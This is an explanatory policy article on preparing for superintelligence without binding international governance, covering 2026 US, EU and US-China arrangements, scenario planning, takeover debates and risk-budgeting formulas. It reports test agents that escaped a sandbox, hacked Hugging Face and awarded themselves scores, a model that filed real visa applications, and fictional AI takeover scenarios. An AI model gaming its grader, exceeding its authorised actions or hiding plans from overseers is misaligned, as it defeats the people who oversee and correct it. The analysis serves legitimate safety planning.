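# How to plan for superintelligence that arrives without coordinated governance

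## What it means to plan without coordinated governance

Planning for superintelligence without coordinated governance is the part of AI policy concerned with how states, companies and societies can survive if AI systems far more capable than humans arrive before anyone has agreed on enforceable limits. Planners prepare for the possibility that efforts to reach such an agreement, which are the focus of most work on AI governance, will fail or succeed too late. They borrow from emergency planning, nuclear strategy, public health and computer security. As defence ministries and civil protection agencies already do for other dangers, they have to work out which events to prepare for, how to stop them, and how to get through the ones that nobody stopped.

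Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. A system that matches skilled professionals across the board does not qualify either, and researchers usually call that artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The word has recently gained a much looser meaning in the US government. President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 about the terms that federal agencies use. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that the order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", so an American official who refers to "SI" may mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

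Coordinated governance means binding, verified limits on AI development that the main states and developers all observe. This definition excludes pledges that companies can drop at will, treaties without inspections, and strict laws in a single country, which leave developers elsewhere free to carry on.

Planners can sort their measures into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops one under way from reaching global scale, and resilience lets people and institutions survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. Towns deal with fire this way. Fire regulations reduce the number of fires that start, the fire brigade tries to hold each fire to a single house, and insurance pays for rebuilding. With AI, a developer practices prevention by keeping a dangerous model locked inside its own computers. A government can respond if it is able to cut off AI agents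 spreading through other people's networks, and a country has some resilience if it can still feed itself with those networks down. No layer needs to be perfect, because a disaster has to get past all three. If the layers fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their failure rates.

The comparison makes planning for AI look easier than it is, though. Fire brigades have learned from a great many fires, and fires can't anticipate the brigade's response. A misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might foresee the response and disable it first, in which case the layers would fail together.

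### What the existing arrangements can compel

By December 2026 there is a fair amount of AI governance, some of it with legal force, but none of it meets the full definition above.

The American federal government relies mainly on promises. In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). A company that broke them might face bad publicity and an angry White House, but the Accord cannot force it to comply.

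On 4 October, after the Accord, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to submit recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its goals are in tension, since it must coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while also examining the risks, recommending what role the government should play, and reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks. Clayton has emphasized staying ahead, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," in a remark that STL.News repeats.

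The Force does not appear to have reported yet, but its deadline has not passed. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, while counting from the announcement gives 1 February. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. They asked the President's science advisers to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

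The Force has moved fastest on incident reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the small case that prompted this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way before the company disclosed the episode. The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who is one of its leaders, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published incident practices, which are also voluntary. MeriTalk reports that Clayton has since said the Force is considering mandatory reporting. That would create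 a legal duty to report accidents, but it would not limit what a company may build.

Congress could impose limits but has not. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for the largest training runs. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

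The November 2026 elections made a federal AI law more likely, but Trump, who opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill, remains the main obstacle. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so even a united Democratic party would need roughly thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could win that many votes, including a duty to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it) and perhaps mandatory incident reports to Congress.

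Some states already have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the way California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel that go considerably further. They include a 48-hour reporting window, mandatory independent testing, and a power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Random Lengths News,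 *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The cap is only a proposal so far, but it would come closer to a limit on development than anything now in American law.

State law can also weaken. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that the Electronic Privacy Information Center says drops many important safety and testing requirements. It did so while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A presidential order in December 2025 had already created a federal task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court.

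On paper, the European Union has the strongest powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not said this before in connection with actual incidents.

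The Commission has used these powers cautiously. It wrote to all the main AI companies in August. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about test agents that had broken out and entered other companies' systems, including the July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She told ECO that investigations may follow, in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday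 with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in July. More staff would not bring every model under EU law, which governs models that companies offer in Europe and so excludes any that a developer trains and runs only in the United States or China.

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, are talking to each other about AI. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they added one substantive commitment, that no major military operation should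 begin without human involvement. Bessent described it in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), where he also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the outcome as broader than Bessent does.

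The terms that officials have described don't let either country inspect the other's AI projects or cap model capabilities. Trump seems unwilling to go further. At the same summit, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

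### Whether superintelligence could come first

Binding international limits look unlikely while the present US government holds its position. It is much harder to judge whether superintelligence could arrive in that time, partly because the usual measures of AI capability were not designed to answer that question. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis index each combine results from many tests into one score per model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that in November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Those scores are good evidence of a close race, in which neither company can slow down for long without losing its place. But neither index specifies a score that would count as superintelligence, so the results give little indication of how far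 away it is.

Evidence from outside the test suites is more striking but less tidy. The advocacy outlet Common Dreams reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, believes he and Claude have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open since 1859. The outlet says the proof remains unverified. If it holds up, it would show that AI can contribute at the highest level in one field, but not that it can do so in nearly all fields. The escaped test agents and the visa applications show that models far short of superintelligence already act in the world in ways their developers neither ordered nor noticed in time.

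Forecasts of superintelligence differ widely. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. Common Dreams quotes Wang, Hinton and Prescod-Weinstein. Their statements are convictions more than worked-out forecasts, and Wang has a product to sell. Even if a one-year timeline is improbable, it matters here because it would end before the new Congress is halfway through its term.

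### Prudence, or giving up too early

Supporters of planning for failed coordination regard it as ordinary prudence. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point to the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They argue that policymakers in each case could see many of the forces at work but had to improvise because they had no plan for the hardest version of events. In *Planning and Preparedness*, the research organisation RAND argues that the tools for a crisis have to exist long before it begins, and that some of them are "no regret" investments that benefit a society even if the danger never appears. Preparing would waste some money if a treaty arrives after all, but being unprepared without one could mean losing everything. Preparation also need not weaken support for a treaty, just as people who buy fire insurance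 generally still support fire regulations.

Opponents reply that planning for a lack of coordination makes coordination less likely. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and wants a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China worries about existential risk too and that giving up on international policy early is a loser's attitude. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and then negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Such remarks reflect a worry that if each government plans on the assumption that the other will never sign a treaty, each will see the other preparing to act alone, and neither will sign. Another worry is that a government with a long emergency plan may feel less need for a treaty, even if the plan would be useless against a superintelligence.

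The critics can find some support in the planners' own words. Chorev and Predd want Washington to mitigate risks and, in the same sentence, to "turbocharge" American competitiveness, and the second aim could crowd out the first. But some preparations are much more likely than others to encourage a race. A grain reserve gives Beijing no reason to build AI faster, whereas a crash programme to stay ahead does. Export controls on chips are a harder case. Wiblin thinks that tightening them would improve America's bargaining position in any future treaty talks, but it is just as possible that China would take them as proof that no fair treaty is on offer. There is little evidence to settle the point, since the two countries have yet to negotiate over binding limits on AI development.

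## Choosing the scenarios to plan for

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive range from within a year to never, and nobody can determine which is right in time for planners to use the answer. Scenario planning lets them prepare without knowing. Planners describe several very different futures, in enough detail to imagine acting in them, and look for measures that would work in more than one. The US military games out a war over Taiwan this way. Intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices also use versions of the method, according to *AI 2040*, a proposal from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project.

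Planners begin by listing what they don't know, and then throw most of the list away. An uncertainty stays only if a different answer would lead to a different decision. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic reaches superintelligence first matters a great deal to their shareholders, but a country building up its food reserves would do the same thing either way. Five uncertainties pass the test here:

- How fast AI progresses. A vaccine plant that takes four years to build is useless if the danger comes in one.
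- How many developers are in the lead. A government can watch one company closely. It can't do that with ten companies in several countries, or with everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run.
- Whether the AI is misaligned. If it obeys its owners, the danger lies with the owners, and elections, courts and divided command matter more than containment.
- Whether attack or defence has the advantage. If AI helps defenders patch software faster than it helps attackers break in, spreading it widely makes people safer. If attackers gain more, every release adds to the danger.
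- How much warning there is. A response team needs some. Without any, only the measures already in place count.

Even two answers to each question give 32 combinations, too many to write out. Planners remove inconsistent combinations, such as an overnight leap to superintelligence that comes with years of warning, and keep a handful that differ as much as possible from one another. Foresight specialists call this morphological analysis.

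They then test each proposed measure against every scenario. Suppose a government is considering paying for much better security around model weights. That would help against thieves who want a dangerous model for a cyberattack. It would do nothing for people who are slowly losing their jobs and influence to AI that works as intended. It might even help one company dominate everyone else, because its rivals could no longer catch up by stealing its models. A planner who considered only cyberattacks would miss that risk.

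### What the published scenarios cover

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes it as a narrative forecast of AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own research. Late in 2027, its staff find evidence that their newest model is misaligned, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the model because it fears losing to China. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, wins the trust of the government and the military, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then uses drones to hunt down the people hiding in bunkers. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and a small group of people ends up controlling superintelligence.

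AI 2027 describes the order of events well and shows how ordinary the fatal decision might look to the people making it. But it follows a single chain of events. The race ending is of little use in planning for terrorists with an open-weight model, and it doesn't include a takeover attempt that fails early and leaves the world frightened but intact. It also assumes that resilience achieves nothing, which a planner ought to question.

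The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considers a wider range of scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) chart five scenarios by the speed of progress and how concentrated development of the best systems is. They write out each one year by year, with more than one possible ending. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good data and investors lose patience, so progress flattens by late 2026. That assumption now looks much less plausible. In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now manage around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

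One ending of "The Plateau" is still useful because it shows how misuse could follow from a single release. A leading company makes a breakthrough in mid-2027. Four months later, a rival publishes an open-weight model that is nearly as good, with guardrails meant to stop people from retraining it for harm. By December, a research collective has removed them without making the model any worse. Hackers use the uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and town halls, and nobody can recall them. In "Big AI", by contrast, strict limits on open models leave a few firms in charge, and one ending raises the question of what happens if even governments can't challenge them. Restricting open models would therefore have prevented the first disaster, but it helps to cause the second. The main gap is that neither axis of the chart shows whether the AI is misaligned, so two futures at the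 same spot could need opposite plans.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that thinks near-term superintelligence would probably kill everyone, sorts futures by what governments do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four. "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, is a form of coordinated governance. The other three are the ones that matter for planning without it: a US National Project, in which Washington races to control AI worldwide; Light-Touch, which is close to the present arrangement; and Threat of Sabotage, in which states keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger they see in each future:

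| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. These ratings are the judgement of two people who argue for a halt, and someone with more faith in the US government would fill in the second row differently. It is still plausible that moving from Light-Touch to a national project lowers the risk of misuse and raises the risks of war and dictatorship. A country therefore can't prepare for only one of these risks and rely on its government's choices to reduce the others. MIRI's set covers catastrophe itself least. In its diagram of how one future leads to another, MIRI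 assumes that people avoid disaster at every step. None of the four futures centres on a Chinese project that pulls ahead.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider only futures in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans. They classify these by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. With the unintended case, that makes five categories, and every such event must fall into at least one. In their unintended example, robots become friends, then workers, then legal persons and voters, while humans become a poor minority. Farms close because solar panels and machinery earn more than crops, and most people starve although no one wished them harm. In the example for states, commanders program drone fleets to attack whenever a rival crosses a line, and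 each counterattack crosses another line. In the example for institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen after reserving the vaccine for its staff.

Critch and Tsimerman list culprits to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. The list serves that purpose well, but it is less useful for choosing defences, because a country would need the same masks and vaccines against a pathogen whether a company, a terrorist or a misaligned AI used it. The taxonomy also deliberately excludes everything short of near-total killing, including a permanent dictatorship and a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, where preparation might make a great difference. It leaves out solutions and extinction through falling birth rates by design as well.

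### The survival-stories argument

All these sets describe how things go wrong. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end in *AI Survival Stories*. They take a two-step argument for doom, in which AI systems become extremely powerful and extremely powerful AI systems destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of the steps fails. There are four ways for that to happen, and each gives a survival story:

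1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity dies only if all four stories fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the plateau fails, times the chance that the ban fails given that there was no plateau, and so on for the other two. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

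For planners who assume that coordination fails, the sum looks worse. The ban is gone, and if superintelligence has arrived, so is the technical plateau. That leaves alignment and oversight:

| Chance given to each story at its turn | All four stories | No ban | No ban and no plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 10% | 66% | 73% | 81% |

So someone who seems relaxed about AI, putting the overall risk at 6%, should put it at 25% in the situation planners are preparing for. This is a good reason to state which situation a probability refers to.

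These numbers rest on several shaky assumptions. People tend to judge each story separately, but the formula needs the chance that each one holds after the others have failed. For example, a superintelligence whose alignment has failed might also be good at hiding it. If that cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 20%, the risk rises from one in four to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The risk also grows over time, because oversight with a 99% chance of holding in any given year has only about a 60% chance of holding for fifty years.

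Other corrections lower the estimated risk. The second step of the argument treats destruction as all or nothing, but an AI might try to take over and lose, or might kill a great many people without killing everyone. If planners gave this fifth survival story a 20% chance, a 25% risk of doom would fall to 20%. Response and resilience would also enter the calculation here, as they have no place in the original four stories. The result also depends on how someone splits up the argument. Every extra survival story lowers the probability of doom, and breaking the doom argument into ten necessary steps could make that probability look tiny. The product is therefore a poor guide to how worried to be. It is more useful for identifying which survival story a person is relying on and whether anyone is working to make it come true.

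### Writing a policy out step by step

A policy's flaws may not be obvious from a summary until someone tries to describe the policy working. The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for having a policy's supporters write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If they struggle, they learn that the policy is less likely to work than they thought, or that it has side effects they hadn't admitted.

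The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on for serious AI incidents is a good test case. Suppose agents escape from a Chinese company on a Friday night. First, the company has to notice, and European officials have found that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. It then has to tell Beijing, even though it may expect to be punished. Beijing must decide to admit the failure to its main rival while the facts are still unclear. Washington has to believe the message and rule out that it is a cover story for a cyberattack. Even if all this happens by Saturday, the two governments have agreed only to talk, so nobody knows who should disconnect what. The channel may still be useful, but the scenario shows that it needs a rule on when to call and a list of actions to take afterwards, both of which are much easier to work out before an incident.

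Few people in AI policy test proposals this way. The AI Futures Project suggests that they have little incentive to, because scrutinizing one's own proposal turns up embarrassing problems and scrutinizing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain. It tested its own proposal in *AI 2040*, and compares the difficulty to that of predicting how best to fight a third world war.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written, so a skilled writer can make a bad plan's success seem inevitable. Planners can guard against this by asking a critic to write the next step whenever the story depends on a choice by an opponent, such as a foreign government or a misaligned AI.

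### Christiano's account of an AI takeover

The scenario people argue about most is AI takeover. Paul Christiano made the most prominent recent case for expecting one in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique for training chatbots on human feedback, and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but speaks for himself. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Trump, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

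His story begins with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents in a sealed environment, where they found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks and realised that they would lose marks if the graders caught them. They got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grading. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that in less than a week the agents controlled parts of OpenAI's own system and were awarding themselves high scores.

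Christiano asks what the same failure would look like with the systems of 2028. Agents protecting a false score would have a reason to treat the people who might correct it as obstacles. They would want to distract those people and to hack or manipulate whatever those people relied on. The agents might take over the company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the next one easier. According to the introduction to Christiano's published lectures, the July failure lacked two parts of this scenario, since the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

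Much depends on whether one compromised company would lead to the next. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people don't believe it would. His summary includes milder endings in which the AI collects its reward and has no interest in further control, the AI holds back because of the risks, or people notice in time to fix the problem.

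Christiano gives different probabilities of AI takeover for different conditions. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, which he does not expect. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip without that condition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he gave a chance of perhaps one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year unless developers slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence rushed in this way would have a more than 30% chance of taking over.

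His estimates have also changed quickly. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Infobae. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, links the change to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, and to findings about progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no comparable past events to count, so any figure is a subjective opinion. An estimate that more than doubles in two months is better read as a sign that a well-informed person is alarmed than as a measurement.

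Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, thinks it would be much harder for an AI to get from hacking to military power than people like Christiano suppose. He made this argument in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), which he wrote before the lectures. To seize military power, he says, an AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or get military leaders to stand down. Most existing weapons are under guard, disconnected from the internet and dependent on human crews. He says that agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of his company's equipment. He also doesn't expect the armed forces to hand everything over to AI soon, since the Pentagon still used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.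 He accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them, especially while people are growing more alert to the danger.

Steckler's argument is convincing for helicopters but less so for a pathogen, as in the race ending of AI 2027, because an AI wouldn't need to capture an army that was too sick to fight. The obstacles he describes may also not be independent, which is a weakness of the survival-stories calculation too. An AI capable enough to persuade generals might also be capable enough to design weapons.

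Other sceptics doubt that AI will advance so quickly. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI rapidly improves itself without needing many more chips at 10–20% over three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both nonetheless agree that the world needs a plan (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan goes further and calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk", on a par with an alien landing (Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term route to extinction but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons (Antena 3, *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*). His position would justify much of the same preparation.

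For planners, the most important disagreement is about how much warnings will help. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman said he expects security failures to give humanity plenty of chances to learn and to stop dangerous development. His interviewer replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button. Both could be right. The Hugging Face attack was a warning that came with at least months to spare, but a warning only helps people who have decided in advance how to respond.

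### Five scenarios for planning

Planners can draw five scenarios from this material, divided by who or what causes the harm and whether people can still stop it. The scenarios overlap, since an escape incident could grow into an AI takeover, and a government might use a misuse catastrophe as an excuse to seize lasting power. MIRI counts war between major powers as a separate risk, but it has no row of its own here because it could follow from several of the five. For example, a state might attack if it believed a rival was about to dominate it. The warning times below are rough judgements, and the one for AI takeover is the most disputed.

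| Scenario | What starts it | How much warning | What survival means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape incident | AI agents act outside their authorised limits, for instance to improve a test score, while people can still stop them | Hours to days if monitoring works; otherwise people find out afterwards | People stop the agents, remove any copies and fix the cause before a more capable model repeats the failure |
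| Misuse catastrophe | People use widely available AI for mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or engineered disease | Perhaps months between the release of a dangerous model and its use; little or none before the attack itself | Most people live, and food, power, water and medical care keep working or soon return |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems seize decisive power from humans | Months or years if escape incidents come first and people act on them; possibly none if the AI hides its plans | People keep or regain the power to stop AI; failing that, enough people stay alive and free to rebuild |
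| Domination by one actor | A state, company or small group gains lasting power over everyone else through AI it controls | Months to years if outsiders can see its lead growing; very little if it works in secret | Other states stay independent, and citizens can still remove the people in charge |
| Gradual disempowerment | Employers, officials and consumers replace humans with AI, one sensible-looking step at a time | Years, but no single moment of alarm | People keep an income, political power and the practical ability to reverse the change |

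## Dividing effort between prevention, response and resilience

A government that has settled on its scenarios has to pay for all its preparations from one budget. Money spent on guarding AI laboratories can't also buy vaccines, and vaccines won't help feed people if the power grid fails. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a simple way to compare such choices. It divides humanity's defences against extinction from any cause, including asteroids and nuclear war, into prevention, response and resilience.

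### The three-layer formula

A catastrophe has to do three things to end humanity. It has to start, grow to global scale, and then kill everyone or leave too few people to recover. Let p1 be the chance that it starts, p2 the chance that it becomes global if it has started, and p3 the chance that it causes extinction if it has become global. Then:

risk of extinction = p1 × p2 × p3

If, for illustration, p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.3 and p3 = 0.1, the risk is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%. Halving any one of the three lowers the risk to 0.3%, so planners should look for the factor that takes the least effort to halve.

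Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking how many times a given effort could halve each factor, rather than how many percentage points it could remove. Taking ten points off p1 (from 20% to 10%) halves the risk, while taking ten points off p2 (from 30% to 20%) removes only a third of it. A factor close to 100% is usually a bad target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so they would spend nothing on reducing p2 and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food.

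When every layer has a decent chance of working, they favour investing in all three, because returns diminish. Suppose each successive billion dollars removes this share of whatever risk is left:

| Layer | First billion | Second billion | Third billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Response | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Resilience | 12% | 6% | 3% |

A government with $1 billion should spend it all on prevention. With $3 billion, it should spend $2 billion on prevention and $1 billion on response, which leaves 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 48%, of the original risk. Spending all $3 billion on prevention would leave 57%. Resilience should receive funding only once the budget reaches $4 billion. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that covering all three layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large, a condition people often forget.

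### When AI defeats both later layers

Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned superintelligence could make response and resilience fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a killer AI as an "agency risk", meaning that something is deliberately trying to reach everyone, and note that it could anticipate people's survival plans. But their calculation leaves out interactions between the layers of defence.

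A planner can add them with one more number. Let q be the chance that an AI which has started a catastrophe defeats both later layers, however good they are. The rest of the time, the layers work as before:

risk = p1 × [q + (1 − q) × p2 × p3]

With q = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the risk is 0.2 × [0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03], or 6.4%, more than ten times the earlier figure. Halving p3 now lowers the risk only to 6.2%, while halving p1 lowers it to 3.2%. Even a perfect response and perfect resilience in the remaining 70% of cases would leave a risk of 6%.

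The original formula still holds here if planners use the right numbers. With q = 0.3, a catastrophe that has gone global causes extinction about 63% of the time. Planners would be wrong to keep using 10%, which might suit a pandemic, for an opponent that plans ahead.

How much all this matters depends on q:

| q | Risk | After halving p1 | After halving p3 | After halving q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
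| 0 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 3.5% |

Someone who agrees with Steckler that offline weapons and human crews would stop most takeover attempts might choose a q of 1%, which would give them good reason to fund resilience. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outwit every defence would choose a much higher q and spend nearly the whole budget on prevention. The two could agree on how likely the AI is to attempt a takeover and still set different budgets, because they disagree about what it could do.

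The last column shows a third option, halving q, which at q = 30% does almost as much good as halving p1. Lowering q means building defences that don't share a weakness, such as emergency plans on paper, manual switches, and response teams that can communicate without the networks an AI might control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Adding another food warehouse does little to lower q if an AI can find every warehouse.

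### Why other scenarios need a different split

The takeover result does not apply to escape incidents. In those, people can by definition still stop the agents, so q is close to zero and response is very valuable.

In a misuse catastrophe, q is also low because a released pathogen cannot change its strategy when a city closes its schools, although terrorists can plan around some defences beforehand. An epidemic also grows through many small steps, so responders have repeated chances to slow it, and acting early helps most. Prevention is harder than it looks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and argues that resilience is the urgent priority if restricting access gains no more time than that. Those months still have some value if defenders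 use them to patch software or prepare vaccines.

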